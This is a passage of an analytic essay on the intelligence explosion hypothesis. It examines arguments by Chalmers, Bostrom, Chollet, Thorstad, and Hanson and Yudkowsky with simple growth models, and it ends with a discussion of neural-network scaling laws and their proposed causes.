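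Chalmers's conclusion also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources, a ban or disinclination. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. This exception is so broad that von Foerster could have defended his equation in the same way, by counting couples' preference for smaller families as a defeater. Chalmers's claim could still be refuted, because he does not count diminishing returns as a defeater, but it is not a forecast that an explosion will happen.

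### Bostrom's formula

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the missing premise into a fraction, which Thorstad sets out as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, measured as the amount of this weighted effort needed to produce one unit of gain. The formula is true by definition, because recalcitrance is the effort divided by the rate of improvement.

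Ohm's law has the same form. If resistance just means voltage divided by current, the law is true of any object. Experiments made it a discovery by showing that the ratio stays the same in a metal wire as the voltage changes. Bostrom's formula likewise needs a claim about how recalcitrance changes as the system improves, and he suggests that it falls in inverse proportion to intelligence.

Let I be the system's intelligence, starting at 1. Outside engineers contribute a constant effort of 1 and the system contributes an effort of I. Bostrom's assumption then gives

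dI/dt = k(1 + I)I

In the top row of the table, k is set so that the engineers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, which reproduces the figures Thorstad reports from Bostrom's model. The other rows use the same starting rate but different assumptions about recalcitrance.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Doubles after | Grows 1,000-fold after | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
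| falls in inverse proportion | 7.5 months | just under 18 months | 18 months |
| stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years | never |
| rises in proportion | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years | never |

All three rows fit the formula, so it does not explain the difference between 18 months and two thousand years. It only labels the cause "recalcitrance". The label helps both sides identify what they need to find out, but the explanation has to come from whatever makes recalcitrance rise or fall.

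Bostrom's evidence is historical. He supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with better software and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If effort is constant and the gains keep growing, recalcitrance must be falling. Thorstad answers that doubling a computer's transistors does not double its intelligence, and that effort was far from constant, since the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

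Thorstad's point about intelligence is strong, but his point about effort weakens the argument less than he thinks. Bostrom defines recalcitrance per unit of gain, not per doubling. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million. Since effort rose only eighteen-fold, the effort behind each added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. If the designers had been AIs whose output grew in proportion to the hardware, these numbers would give a growth exponent of about 1.8. Thorstad concludes that the record would not support even exponential growth in intelligence, but that conclusion depends on intelligence lagging far behind hardware.

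### Chollet and the rest of the system

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network software, criticised the self-improvement loop itself in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence depends on a body, tools, other people and a culture as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone achieves little. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. Mind Matters (2018) quotes Chollet's observation that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than its own. He wrote that if anything creates superhuman AI, it will be civilisation as a whole, and that a single AI will be no more able than a single person to create something more intelligent than itself.

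Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk. He pointed out that chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, yet humans became far more capable than them. He argued that differences among humans are a poor guide to what is possible, since all human brains share nearly the same design. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that played Go against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game, which no single person could have done.

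AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general claim that one system cannot outdo a civilisation's accumulated knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about AI research. A computer can play millions of games of Go quickly, and the winner is always clear, whereas testing an idea about AI may mean training a large model for weeks. Chollet's point that intelligence depends on its surroundings therefore still applies in a more modest form, because AI research depends on experiments.

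His other argument is that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. Better robots build better robots, empires use their armies to gain more territory, and science produces tools for doing more science. He wrote that such systems tend to improve at a steady pace or level off because other parts of the system become bottlenecks. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) had earlier modelled a scientific field as 100 possible discoveries of random importance and difficulty. Each researcher in turn makes the most valuable discoveries they can manage. On average, the first researcher has an impact of 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

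Chollet then assumed that the discoveries of a self-improving AI would shrink by a constant factor each time, as in the earlier sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, and found that its progress fades towards zero. He therefore assumed what the model was supposed to show. He acknowledges that an infinite supply of discoveries would change the result, and that a large enough supply could allow exponential progress at first.

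Yudkowsky replied that world output has grown exponentially despite the bottlenecks, and that some feedback loops, such as the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, run much faster than others. He broadly agreed that science has recently advanced at a steady pace, but blamed human bureaucracy without giving evidence. A better reply is that science is only partly a closed loop. A discovery in physics does not produce more physicists, because their number depends on births, schools and budgets, whereas a discovery that makes AI researchers cheaper to run does produce more of them, at least until no more computers are available.

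Chollet's position is less absolute than the title of his essay. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. In 2017 he had also described existing AI as hyper-specialised. By January 2025, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, he accepted that a system able to pass ARC-AGI-1, his own test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, has some fluid intelligence, though he added that passing is little indication of how close the system is to human intelligence. This concession weakens his argument from specialisation but not his argument about bottlenecks.

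### Harder ideas and slower steps

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he denies that there is good reason to expect rapid growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He cites von Foerster's equation as one warning against expecting this. He considers accelerating growth an extraordinary claim and argues that its defenders have not produced the evidence it needs.

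Thorstad's main empirical point is that ideas get harder to find because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. He adds that handing the research to machines would not remove the difficulty, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself.

But even if new ideas get harder to find, an explosion is still possible if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also doubles the amount of research that AIs can do. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, each takes longer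 than the one before. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of explosive growth include diminishing research productivity.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a condition of this kind. It separates the returns from making AI more efficient from the returns from making it more capable, and finds that a software-driven explosion requires both to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Thorstad's examples from drugs and farming show that research gets harder, which the model already assumes, but they don't show how that compares with the growth in AI labour.

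Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If a tenth of the time a process takes cannot be shortened, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel concede in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) that some experiments may be impossible to speed up, but they argue that a more intelligent experimenter might find a quicker experiment that answers the same question. This is plausible in some cases, but nobody can know in advance how many.

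In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers think 1,000 times as fast might speed up progress only 50-fold. By the same arithmetic, about 2 per cent of the work could not be sped up, compared with 10 per cent in Thorstad's example, though neither figure was measured. Even the tenfold limit in Thorstad's example would let five years of research fit into six months without runaway growth. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) adds that bottlenecks may multiply as technology becomes more complex, so the outcome depends on whether innovations keep ahead of them.

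Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Across chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. This argument does not clearly pass the measure test. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow tenfold each time. Thorstad can fairly reply that nobody has shown odds of winning to be the right scale either.

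His case is strongest against the most dramatic predictions. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to recent criticism by philosophers, agrees that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but still finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

### Three complaints that need different answers

Critics of Good's argument tend to conflate three complaints: nobody has explained why the self-improvement loop should work, nobody has measured its strength, and "intelligence" is not one quantity. A theory of local mechanisms would answer the first complaint by showing which parts of an AI system make it a good designer and whether a better designer could improve those same parts.

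Chalmers heard a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. If people could train a superteacher, better at teaching than anyone alive, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect this explosion, even though the argument has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests that the limited capacity of pupils' brains would lead to diminishing returns. An AI that designs its successor might escape that limit by giving it a larger or better-organised brain. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires facts about their parts, such as whether brain capacity can be increased.

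Knowing the mechanism would only partly answer the objection that intelligence is not one quantity. Loosemore and Goertzel think a common-sense idea of intelligence is enough to discuss an explosion. That idea may be enough to recognise an explosion afterwards, but a claim about proportionate gains in intelligence requires a scale to measure them on. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic version of the first.

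He therefore offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the concept of intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The studies of human training give reason for caution about this link, because abilities that go together across a population need not rise together when one of them improves. A theory of an AI system's parts could show whether programming and scientific reasoning rely on the same components, but if they don't, the theory could not turn them into a single quantity.

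Economists can avoid the problem by modelling how efficiently AI does research instead of how intelligent it is. Ord points out that such a model describes growth in the amount of AI labour, or a "labour explosion". This could still transform research, and the extra labour might produce better AI designs, but it would not by itself establish Good's conclusion that machines would become far more intelligent than people.

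Researchers can estimate the strength of the loop without knowing its mechanism, as Kremer did for population. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence on returns to AI research as inconclusive. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Knowing the mechanism would help researchers judge how long a measured strength will last, as knowing the link between income and family size might have done for von Foerster's equation.

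## The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate over which regularities to trust

In 2008, nobody could measure the strength of Good's self-improvement loop, because no machine was yet doing AI research. Forecasters had to take a regularity from economic history, computer chips or evolution and argue that it would still hold. That year, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated which regularities to trust on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts.

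Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself to far beyond human level within weeks or hours, an event he called "foom". Hanson expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but across a whole economy. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and both considered long-run trends suggestive but not decisive. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 per cent.

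### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson divided history into long periods of steady exponential growth, separated by rare jumps to a faster rate. The table gives his approximate doubling times for the human economy.

| Period | Began (years ago) | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million | 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 10,000 | 900 years | 280-fold |
| Industry | 200 | 15 years | 60-fold |

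If the next jump is about as large as the last two, the economy's doubling time will shrink from 15 years to between 20 days and three months. In 2008 Hanson forecast a doubling time of a week to a month, and Yudkowsky cites another forecast of a month to a year. Two past jumps are weak evidence for any such forecast. Even at the slow end of Hanson's 2008 range, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

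Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before. His *Foom Debate, Again*, a later restatement, calls the past jumps a weak prior. Over the last few million years, dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone, but growth has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more factor, and Hanson thought a single new factor unlikely to cause another jump without some special reason to expect one.

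Hanson's growth modes are also only one way to summarise the record. Von Foerster's population equation described much of the same acceleration with one smooth curve, which implied infinite growth by a specific date, whereas Hanson's modes imply a jump to a new finite rate at an unknown date. Yudkowsky called this problem underconstraint, meaning that the same history can "verify" several abstractions that disagree about what comes next.

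Hanson also used Douglas Engelbart's work as a test case for the feedback loop. In 1962 Engelbart, an engineer, proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison astonishing. He thought the important factor was how quickly a competitor could use its output to improve itself, and a better mouse did little to improve the brains of the people who designed it.

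### When the causes change

Yudkowsky's main objection to Hanson's extrapolation was that it assumed a high-level pattern would continue after its underlying causes changed. His example was Moore's law, a trend produced by human engineers whose thinking speed has stayed about the same. If minds running a million times as fast took over the work, they could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It would be very odd if they still took about two years to produce the next generation of chips, even with experiments and factories slowing them down.

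Yudkowsky's post *Whence Your Abstractions?* draws the same distinction using hemlock. One can predict that Socrates will die after drinking it either by noting that other people who drank it died or by knowing what a chemical in it does where nerves meet muscles. The second method could still work for a creature that nobody had seen drink hemlock, provided its nerves and muscles were similar enough to a human's.

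The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to economic models in 1976. Yudkowsky (2013) summarises his argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. While the US central bank was trying to moderate inflation, economists observed that higher inflation went with lower unemployment, a trade-off known as the Phillips curve. When the bank tolerated more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that to predict the effects of a new policy, economists should model things the policy does not alter, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

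Lucas's critique is the stability test applied to government policy, and it limits what Hanson's forecast can be used for. Yudkowsky objected to predicting a one-month doubling time regardless of what the next big invention was. He thought drugs that added a few IQ points might reduce the doubling time to about seven years, while a self-improving superintelligence would not be bound to one month. Hanson replied that his estimate covered all the possibilities together. He did not claim that every invention would produce the same growth rate, and he was unsure which would produce which. Such an estimate is reasonable before anyone knows what the next invention is, but it is of little use afterward.

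But the critique helps Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because it shows that a curve may shift without showing which way. The direction is fairly obvious for engineers who think faster, but for an AI that redesigns its own mind it depends on how hard the redesign is, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about.

### Test near, apply far

Hanson answered that people always have to understand new things through abstractions, and that which ones are useful depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether a hammer is safe to hold up in a lightning storm needs to know that it is long and conducts electricity, while someone judging it as wall art needs to know its texture and colour, and neither description is deeper than the other. New abstractions are easy to invent, so he wanted people to test them on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. The economic literature on growth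 had passed many such tests, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out most of his categories himself.

Psychologists have some evidence for this caution. People estimate when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling last year's date than by imagining this year's trips. Recalling last year's date is an example of the *outside view*, which relies on similar past cases and ignores the details of the present one. Yudkowsky accepted the result for shopping, where this year closely resembles last year, but pointed out that people using the outside view disagreed about which past cases resembled AI. Hanson chose farming and industry, the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and someone in an online discussion chose prophecies of a new world, which have never come true.

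Yudkowsky also asked which abstractions, tested before humans existed, would have predicted the effects of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to predict them well. This concession limits his rule. Familiar abstractions are safer on average, but they will fail on rare events that have no good precedent, and the two men disagreed about whether AI is such an event.

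Hanson and Yudkowsky both used system-level explanations. Hanson reasoned about the capacity of the world economy, and Yudkowsky about the total power of whatever process produces new designs. Neither could name the parts of an AI that would make it good at AI research. Hanson trusted a pattern if it had proved useful on earlier data, which is close to the forecast test, whereas Yudkowsky trusted one if the causes behind it would stay the same, which is close to the stability test.

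### Turning the optimiser on itself

Yudkowsky used *optimisation* to mean finding rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones, as natural selection and human engineers both do. He distinguished the search process from its products. Cats did not redesign the natural selection that produced them, and science has not rewired the brains of the people who developed it. A few products, such as sexual reproduction and writing, did improve the search, and he thought progress was faster after them. In his view, a self-improving AI would be the first product able to redesign the whole process that made it.

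Hanson checked this story against history and found a poor match. If improvements to the search drive growth, the largest accelerations should coincide with them. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two coincide with such an improvement. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers, so it is hard to see how writing could have caused the change. Yudkowsky replied that farming had fed more people, who then built cities and invented writing. Hanson asked why anyone should expect an improvement to the search to cause the next acceleration if such improvements had not caused past ones. Yudkowsky's account of farming does not answer this, because on that account writing was a result of the acceleration.

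The mathematical part of Yudkowsky's argument is stronger. The interest on a bond stays the same every year if the holder spends it, but grows exponentially if the holder reinvests it. He expected a similar change when an AI takes over the research that improves it, and thought its progress would either stall quickly or explode. Steady progress would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he called a narrow "keyhole".

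A simple model shows how narrow it is. Let E be all the research effort so far and A the AI's research ability, with A = E^r. The number r, the *returns to research*, is how many times ability doubles when cumulative effort doubles. Human researchers add effort at a constant rate. Once the AI does the research, effort accumulates at a rate equal to its ability, so dE/dt = A. Combining the two equations gives

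dA/dt = rA^(2 − 1/r)

The growth exponent p is therefore 2 − 1/r. In the table, A and E both start at 1, and the human researchers add one unit of effort per unit of time.

| Ability in terms of effort | p | 1,000-fold gain with human researchers | 1,000-fold gain with AI researchers | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| square root (r = 0.5) | 0 | 999,999 | 1,998 | never |
| proportional (r = 1) | 1 | 999 | 6.9 | never |
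| square (r = 2) | 1.5 | 30.6 | 0.97 | t = 1 |
| exponential | 2 | 6.9 | 0.999 | t = 1 |

Yudkowsky was right that growth measured under constant effort is a bad guide to growth under feedback. Growth speeds up in every row, and in the exponential row, a simple version of Moore's law, it becomes infinite. But growth in the top row neither stalls nor explodes. When r is close to 1, a thousandfold improvement (about ten doublings) would also look more like a gradual change of pace than a stall or an explosion. If r is 0.9, the tenth doubling takes twice as long as the first, and if r is 1.1, it takes a little over half as long.

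Yudkowsky thought history favoured the lower rows, because human knowledge had grown roughly exponentially while human brains stayed the same. But the number of people and spending on research also grew enormously. Exponential progress from exponentially growing effort is compatible with r at or below 1.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the problem as one of returns on investment. An AI can use its abilities to get more computing power, run faster or improve its own algorithms. The question is how much further improvement each gain makes possible.

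He illustrated the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction depends on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. The reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late. If k had reached 1.0006 from the prompt neutrons alone, which are released immediately, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

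The reactor's k is a good example of a system-level variable that explains, because its value determined what the whole pile would do and Fermi could raise or lower it by moving a rod. But he could do this safely only because he understood uranium and neutrons well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would make the pile critical. Someone who had only extrapolated the neutron count could have caused a disaster. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understands cognitive algorithms that well, and he hoped only to learn which side of the threshold self-improving AI would be on.

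Yudkowsky described three possibilities. With k well below 1, each improvement takes exponentially more effort than the last and AI progress stalls. With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy in a manageable way, a view he attributed to Hanson. With k far above 1 and short rounds, one AI quickly gets far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky favoured the last, largely because of how he interpreted the evolution of human brains.

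### What human brains show about returns

Yudkowsky concluded from human evolution that better minds had not required exponentially more hardware or time. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

He supported this by pointing to the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If extra thinking had almost no value, mutations that let the brain do the same work with slightly less energy should have led to smaller brains. Instead brains grew, so he inferred that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. For example, more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

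Population genetics sets another limit. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 100,000 therefore has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 768 generations to do so. Mutations with much smaller benefits spread more slowly and are more likely to disappear. If each improvement to the brain had brought only a tiny advantage, we would expect brains to have evolved more slowly than they did.

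These arguments make it unlikely that returns collapsed on the way to human intelligence, but they concern fitness more than thinking. Yudkowsky acknowledged that selection for intelligence probably intensified, which would make progress look easier than it was. His fossil intervals also don't measure intelligence, so calling the two steps comparable requires a judgement about how much ability each one added. This makes the argument weak on the measure test.

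Later modelling weakens the argument from energy in particular. In 2018 the biologists Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner found that human-sized brains evolved in their model when about 60 per cent of the challenges people faced were ecological, such as finding food, 30 per cent involved cooperation and 10 per cent involved competition between groups. In 2024 González-Forero published a model that reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without direct selection for bigger brains. Selection favoured egg follicles that mature late in development, and brain size increased because it was genetically correlated with them. This correlation arose when individuals faced a difficult environment and, apparently, when culture could accumulate.

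If the 2024 model is right, brains could have grown even if the benefits of extra brain tissue did not themselves outweigh its drawbacks, and Yudkowsky's inference fails. A model can reproduce the fossil brain sizes without identifying the true cause, so this one does not refute him. But its condition about culture fits poorly with his wider case, since it suggests that a large brain is useful partly because there is a store of knowledge for it to learn, which is closer to Hanson's view.

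Lucas's critique also applies to Yudkowsky's use of this evidence, because the causes change here too. Natural selection improved human brains by blind trial and error, whereas an AI would improve itself by deliberate engineering. Yudkowsky answered that engineers can foresee designs that evolution almost never reaches, such as freely rotating wheels, and should therefore find each step easier. That is plausible for most steps, but it does not determine the shape of the curve. Engineers might find the early steps far easier than evolution did and the later ones only slightly easier, in which case their progress would slow down where evolution's did not. Yudkowsky recognised this possibility but thought it improbable.

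### One project or a whole economy

Hanson objected less to the speed of Yudkowsky's scenario than to the idea that one project would get so far ahead. He compared minds to cities. New York is enormously valuable, but nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to let one team build a city that dominates the world, because a city's success depends on getting thousands of details right. He also noted that the gains from new growth modes had become more evenly spread over time. Early life left no trace of rivals, while farming and industry spread to many groups, which he attributed mainly to information becoming easier to copy.

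Yudkowsky agreed that copying was crucial. In his 2013 paper he pointed out that China could grow faster than Australia by importing knowledge others had already produced. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so they fell further behind. He expected AIs to be more like the chimpanzees, because two systems with different designs would represent even an apple differently. A system would usually find it easier to learn something itself than to buy the knowledge from a rival.

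The growth exponent also affects this dispute. Suppose two projects share nothing and one starts 10 per cent ahead. Under exponential growth, the leader stays 10 per cent ahead. If growth instead follows dA/dt = A², with starting values of 1 and 1.1, the follower reaches 10 at t = 0.9, when the leader is at 110. A small lead becomes decisive only if growth is faster than exponential and rivals cannot copy the leader's improvements quickly.

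In a 2026 article in *Science*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas treat intelligence explosions as social. This fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge and Chollet's claim that civilisation as a whole would create superhuman AI. But a social explosion could also happen inside one company rather than across an economy. The company could run a large society of AI agents that learn from one another. If it kept all their improvements secret, its project would end up far ahead of the others, as Yudkowsky feared.

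### Who was right?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a GPT-4-era retrospective, checks predictions that the two made in passing between 2008 and 2013. It finds five of them relatively easy to judge.

| Subject | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a database of facts entered by hand | hopeless | promising | Yudkowsky |
| First machine intelligence | ordinary AI | probably a copied human brain | Yudkowsky |
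| Reusing what another AI has learned | hard | easier as designs converge | Hanson |
| Improvements in one project | mostly stay there | spread to others | Hanson |
| Main source of progress | algorithms | hardware and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |

The retrospective concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. Its clearest case is the last row. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. The deep learning boom instead began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose makers used graphics chips so they could make it much bigger. Over the next eight years, the computing power used in machine learning doubled about every six months.

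Some other verdicts are more doubtful. Readers of the retrospective objected that developers usually retrain AI systems from scratch, and that two language models can learn from each other's outputs but can hardly exchange their internal representations. The third and fourth rows are closely related, and counting them as one prediction ties the score at two each. One reader gave Yudkowsky credit for expecting very general designs and an earlier arrival of AI, and Hanson credit for the importance of computing power and of large projects that sell their output.

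The results support Hanson's method only in part. According to the retrospective, he used economic theory to predict correctly that AI designs would become more alike, as designs for other technologies had. But he also relied on established methods when he wrongly expected brain emulation to come first. He extrapolated trends in that field and accepted the view of most older AI researchers that ordinary AI was many decades away.

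In 2021 Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the picture he had presented to Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than his argument required. But it is also evidence against part of that argument, because the progress came from people adding data and computing power, not from AI rewriting itself. In 2008 he had said his analysis ruled out an outcome in which programmers push a mostly non-self-modifying AI to the level of a very smart human and beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly without ever understanding its own workings or undergoing an intelligence explosion. Deep learning has since produced much of that outcome. His prediction can still hold if progress takes off once AI systems understand AI well enough to do the research themselves, a possibility that has only recently begun to be tested.

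Informed people still disagree about whether to expect a fast takeoff. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, makes a sceptic's case, which the host's introduction contrasts with a widespread belief in the field that one is coming. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Both figures are higher than the odds Hanson gave in 2008, but they cover a different event. Hanson's odds were for a single AI suddenly outgrowing everyone else, while the 2026 figures also include an explosion shared among many companies, which would not prove him wrong.

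## Scaling laws: regularities of neural networks and the search for what causes them

In 2007 the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that it may be practically impossible to derive the behaviour of an intelligent system from the rules its parts follow. Complex systems often have overall regularities that nobody can work out from their parts, and Loosemore thought that any intelligent system must be complex to some degree. He therefore wanted AI researchers to work more like experimental psychologists, trying out many candidate mechanisms and measuring how each affects the performance of the whole system.

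Neural networks have since provided a good test of this advice. A neural network is a program with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters, and training changes them in small steps to reduce the program's errors. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers know the rule for each step and can record every weight, so predicting what a network will learn is hard because of complexity, not because anything is hidden.

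Theory at first overestimated how quickly neural networks improve with more data. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows in networks for translation, speech and images. Existing theory implied that the error should fall at least as fast as one over the square root of the amount of data. It fell much more slowly, but along remarkably regular curves.

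### What ten times the computing power buys

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* measures its prediction error. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the calculation uses the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities over a test text. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero.

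Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the best-known *scaling law* in 2020. They found that the loss of a language model falls as a power of the computing power C that developers spend on training it:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power. Some of the paper's trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

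In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a more detailed formula:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 estimates the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, which DeepMind built based on these results, and to a model trained with ten times as much computing power.

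| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 0.247 |
| Ten times the computing power | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.175 |

The larger model's loss is less than 4 per cent lower than Chinchilla's, but the part of the loss above the floor is 29 per cent lower. The typical probability given to the right token rises from 14.4 to 15.5 per cent. All three figures describe the same improvement, and we can't tell from them what the larger model could do that Chinchilla couldn't.

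The two papers reached different conclusions about how to divide additional computing power between model size and training text. The 2020 results implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text, while the 2022 results implied that both should grow about 3.2-fold. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, on a wide range of tests. It was a quarter of the size and trained with the same computing power, but on far more text. Other researchers later traced most of the disagreement to details of the 2020 experiments, including how parameters were counted and how training was tuned. The general shape of the law has been more stable than its constants. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted DeepMind's 2022 data and obtained different values, with a floor of 1.82 and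 exponents of 0.35 and 0.37.

Scaling laws do very well on the forecast test. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted the model's final loss shortly after training began, by extrapolating from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The laws also do well on the intervention test, since developers choose N and D and the loss responds roughly as the formula implies. By Woodward's standard, this makes the laws more than descriptions. But the formula does not explain why the loss follows a power law, or why the exponent is about 0.3 rather than 3.

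### Three proposed causes

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network learns many separate skills, which they called quanta, in order of how often they are needed to predict the training text. Suppose the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1 + α). A network with room for n skills learns the n most common ones, so the combined frequency of the skills it lacks is proportional to 1/n^α. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, the loss above the floor follows a power law, N^(−α). The network may learn each skill suddenly, but there are so many skills that the total loss looks smooth.

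The researchers first tested this on an artificial task made of many small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The network learned individual puzzles abruptly while its average loss fell smoothly, as the theory predicts. For real language models, they grouped tokens by which weights the model would have to change to predict them better, and treated each group as a skill. The frequencies of the groups roughly followed the expected power law, though the researchers called this result tentative.

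The theory also connects the two exponents in DeepMind's formula. A network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, so rarer skills need more text, and the exponent for data should be α/(1 + α), where α is the exponent for parameters. Whether this prediction succeeds depends on which estimates are used. DeepMind's α of 0.34 gives 0.25, reasonably close to its data exponent of 0.28. The refitted α of 0.35 gives 0.26, well below the refitted data exponent of 0.37. The theory also requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent, but in the 2020 paper it is larger, at 0.095 compared with 0.076.

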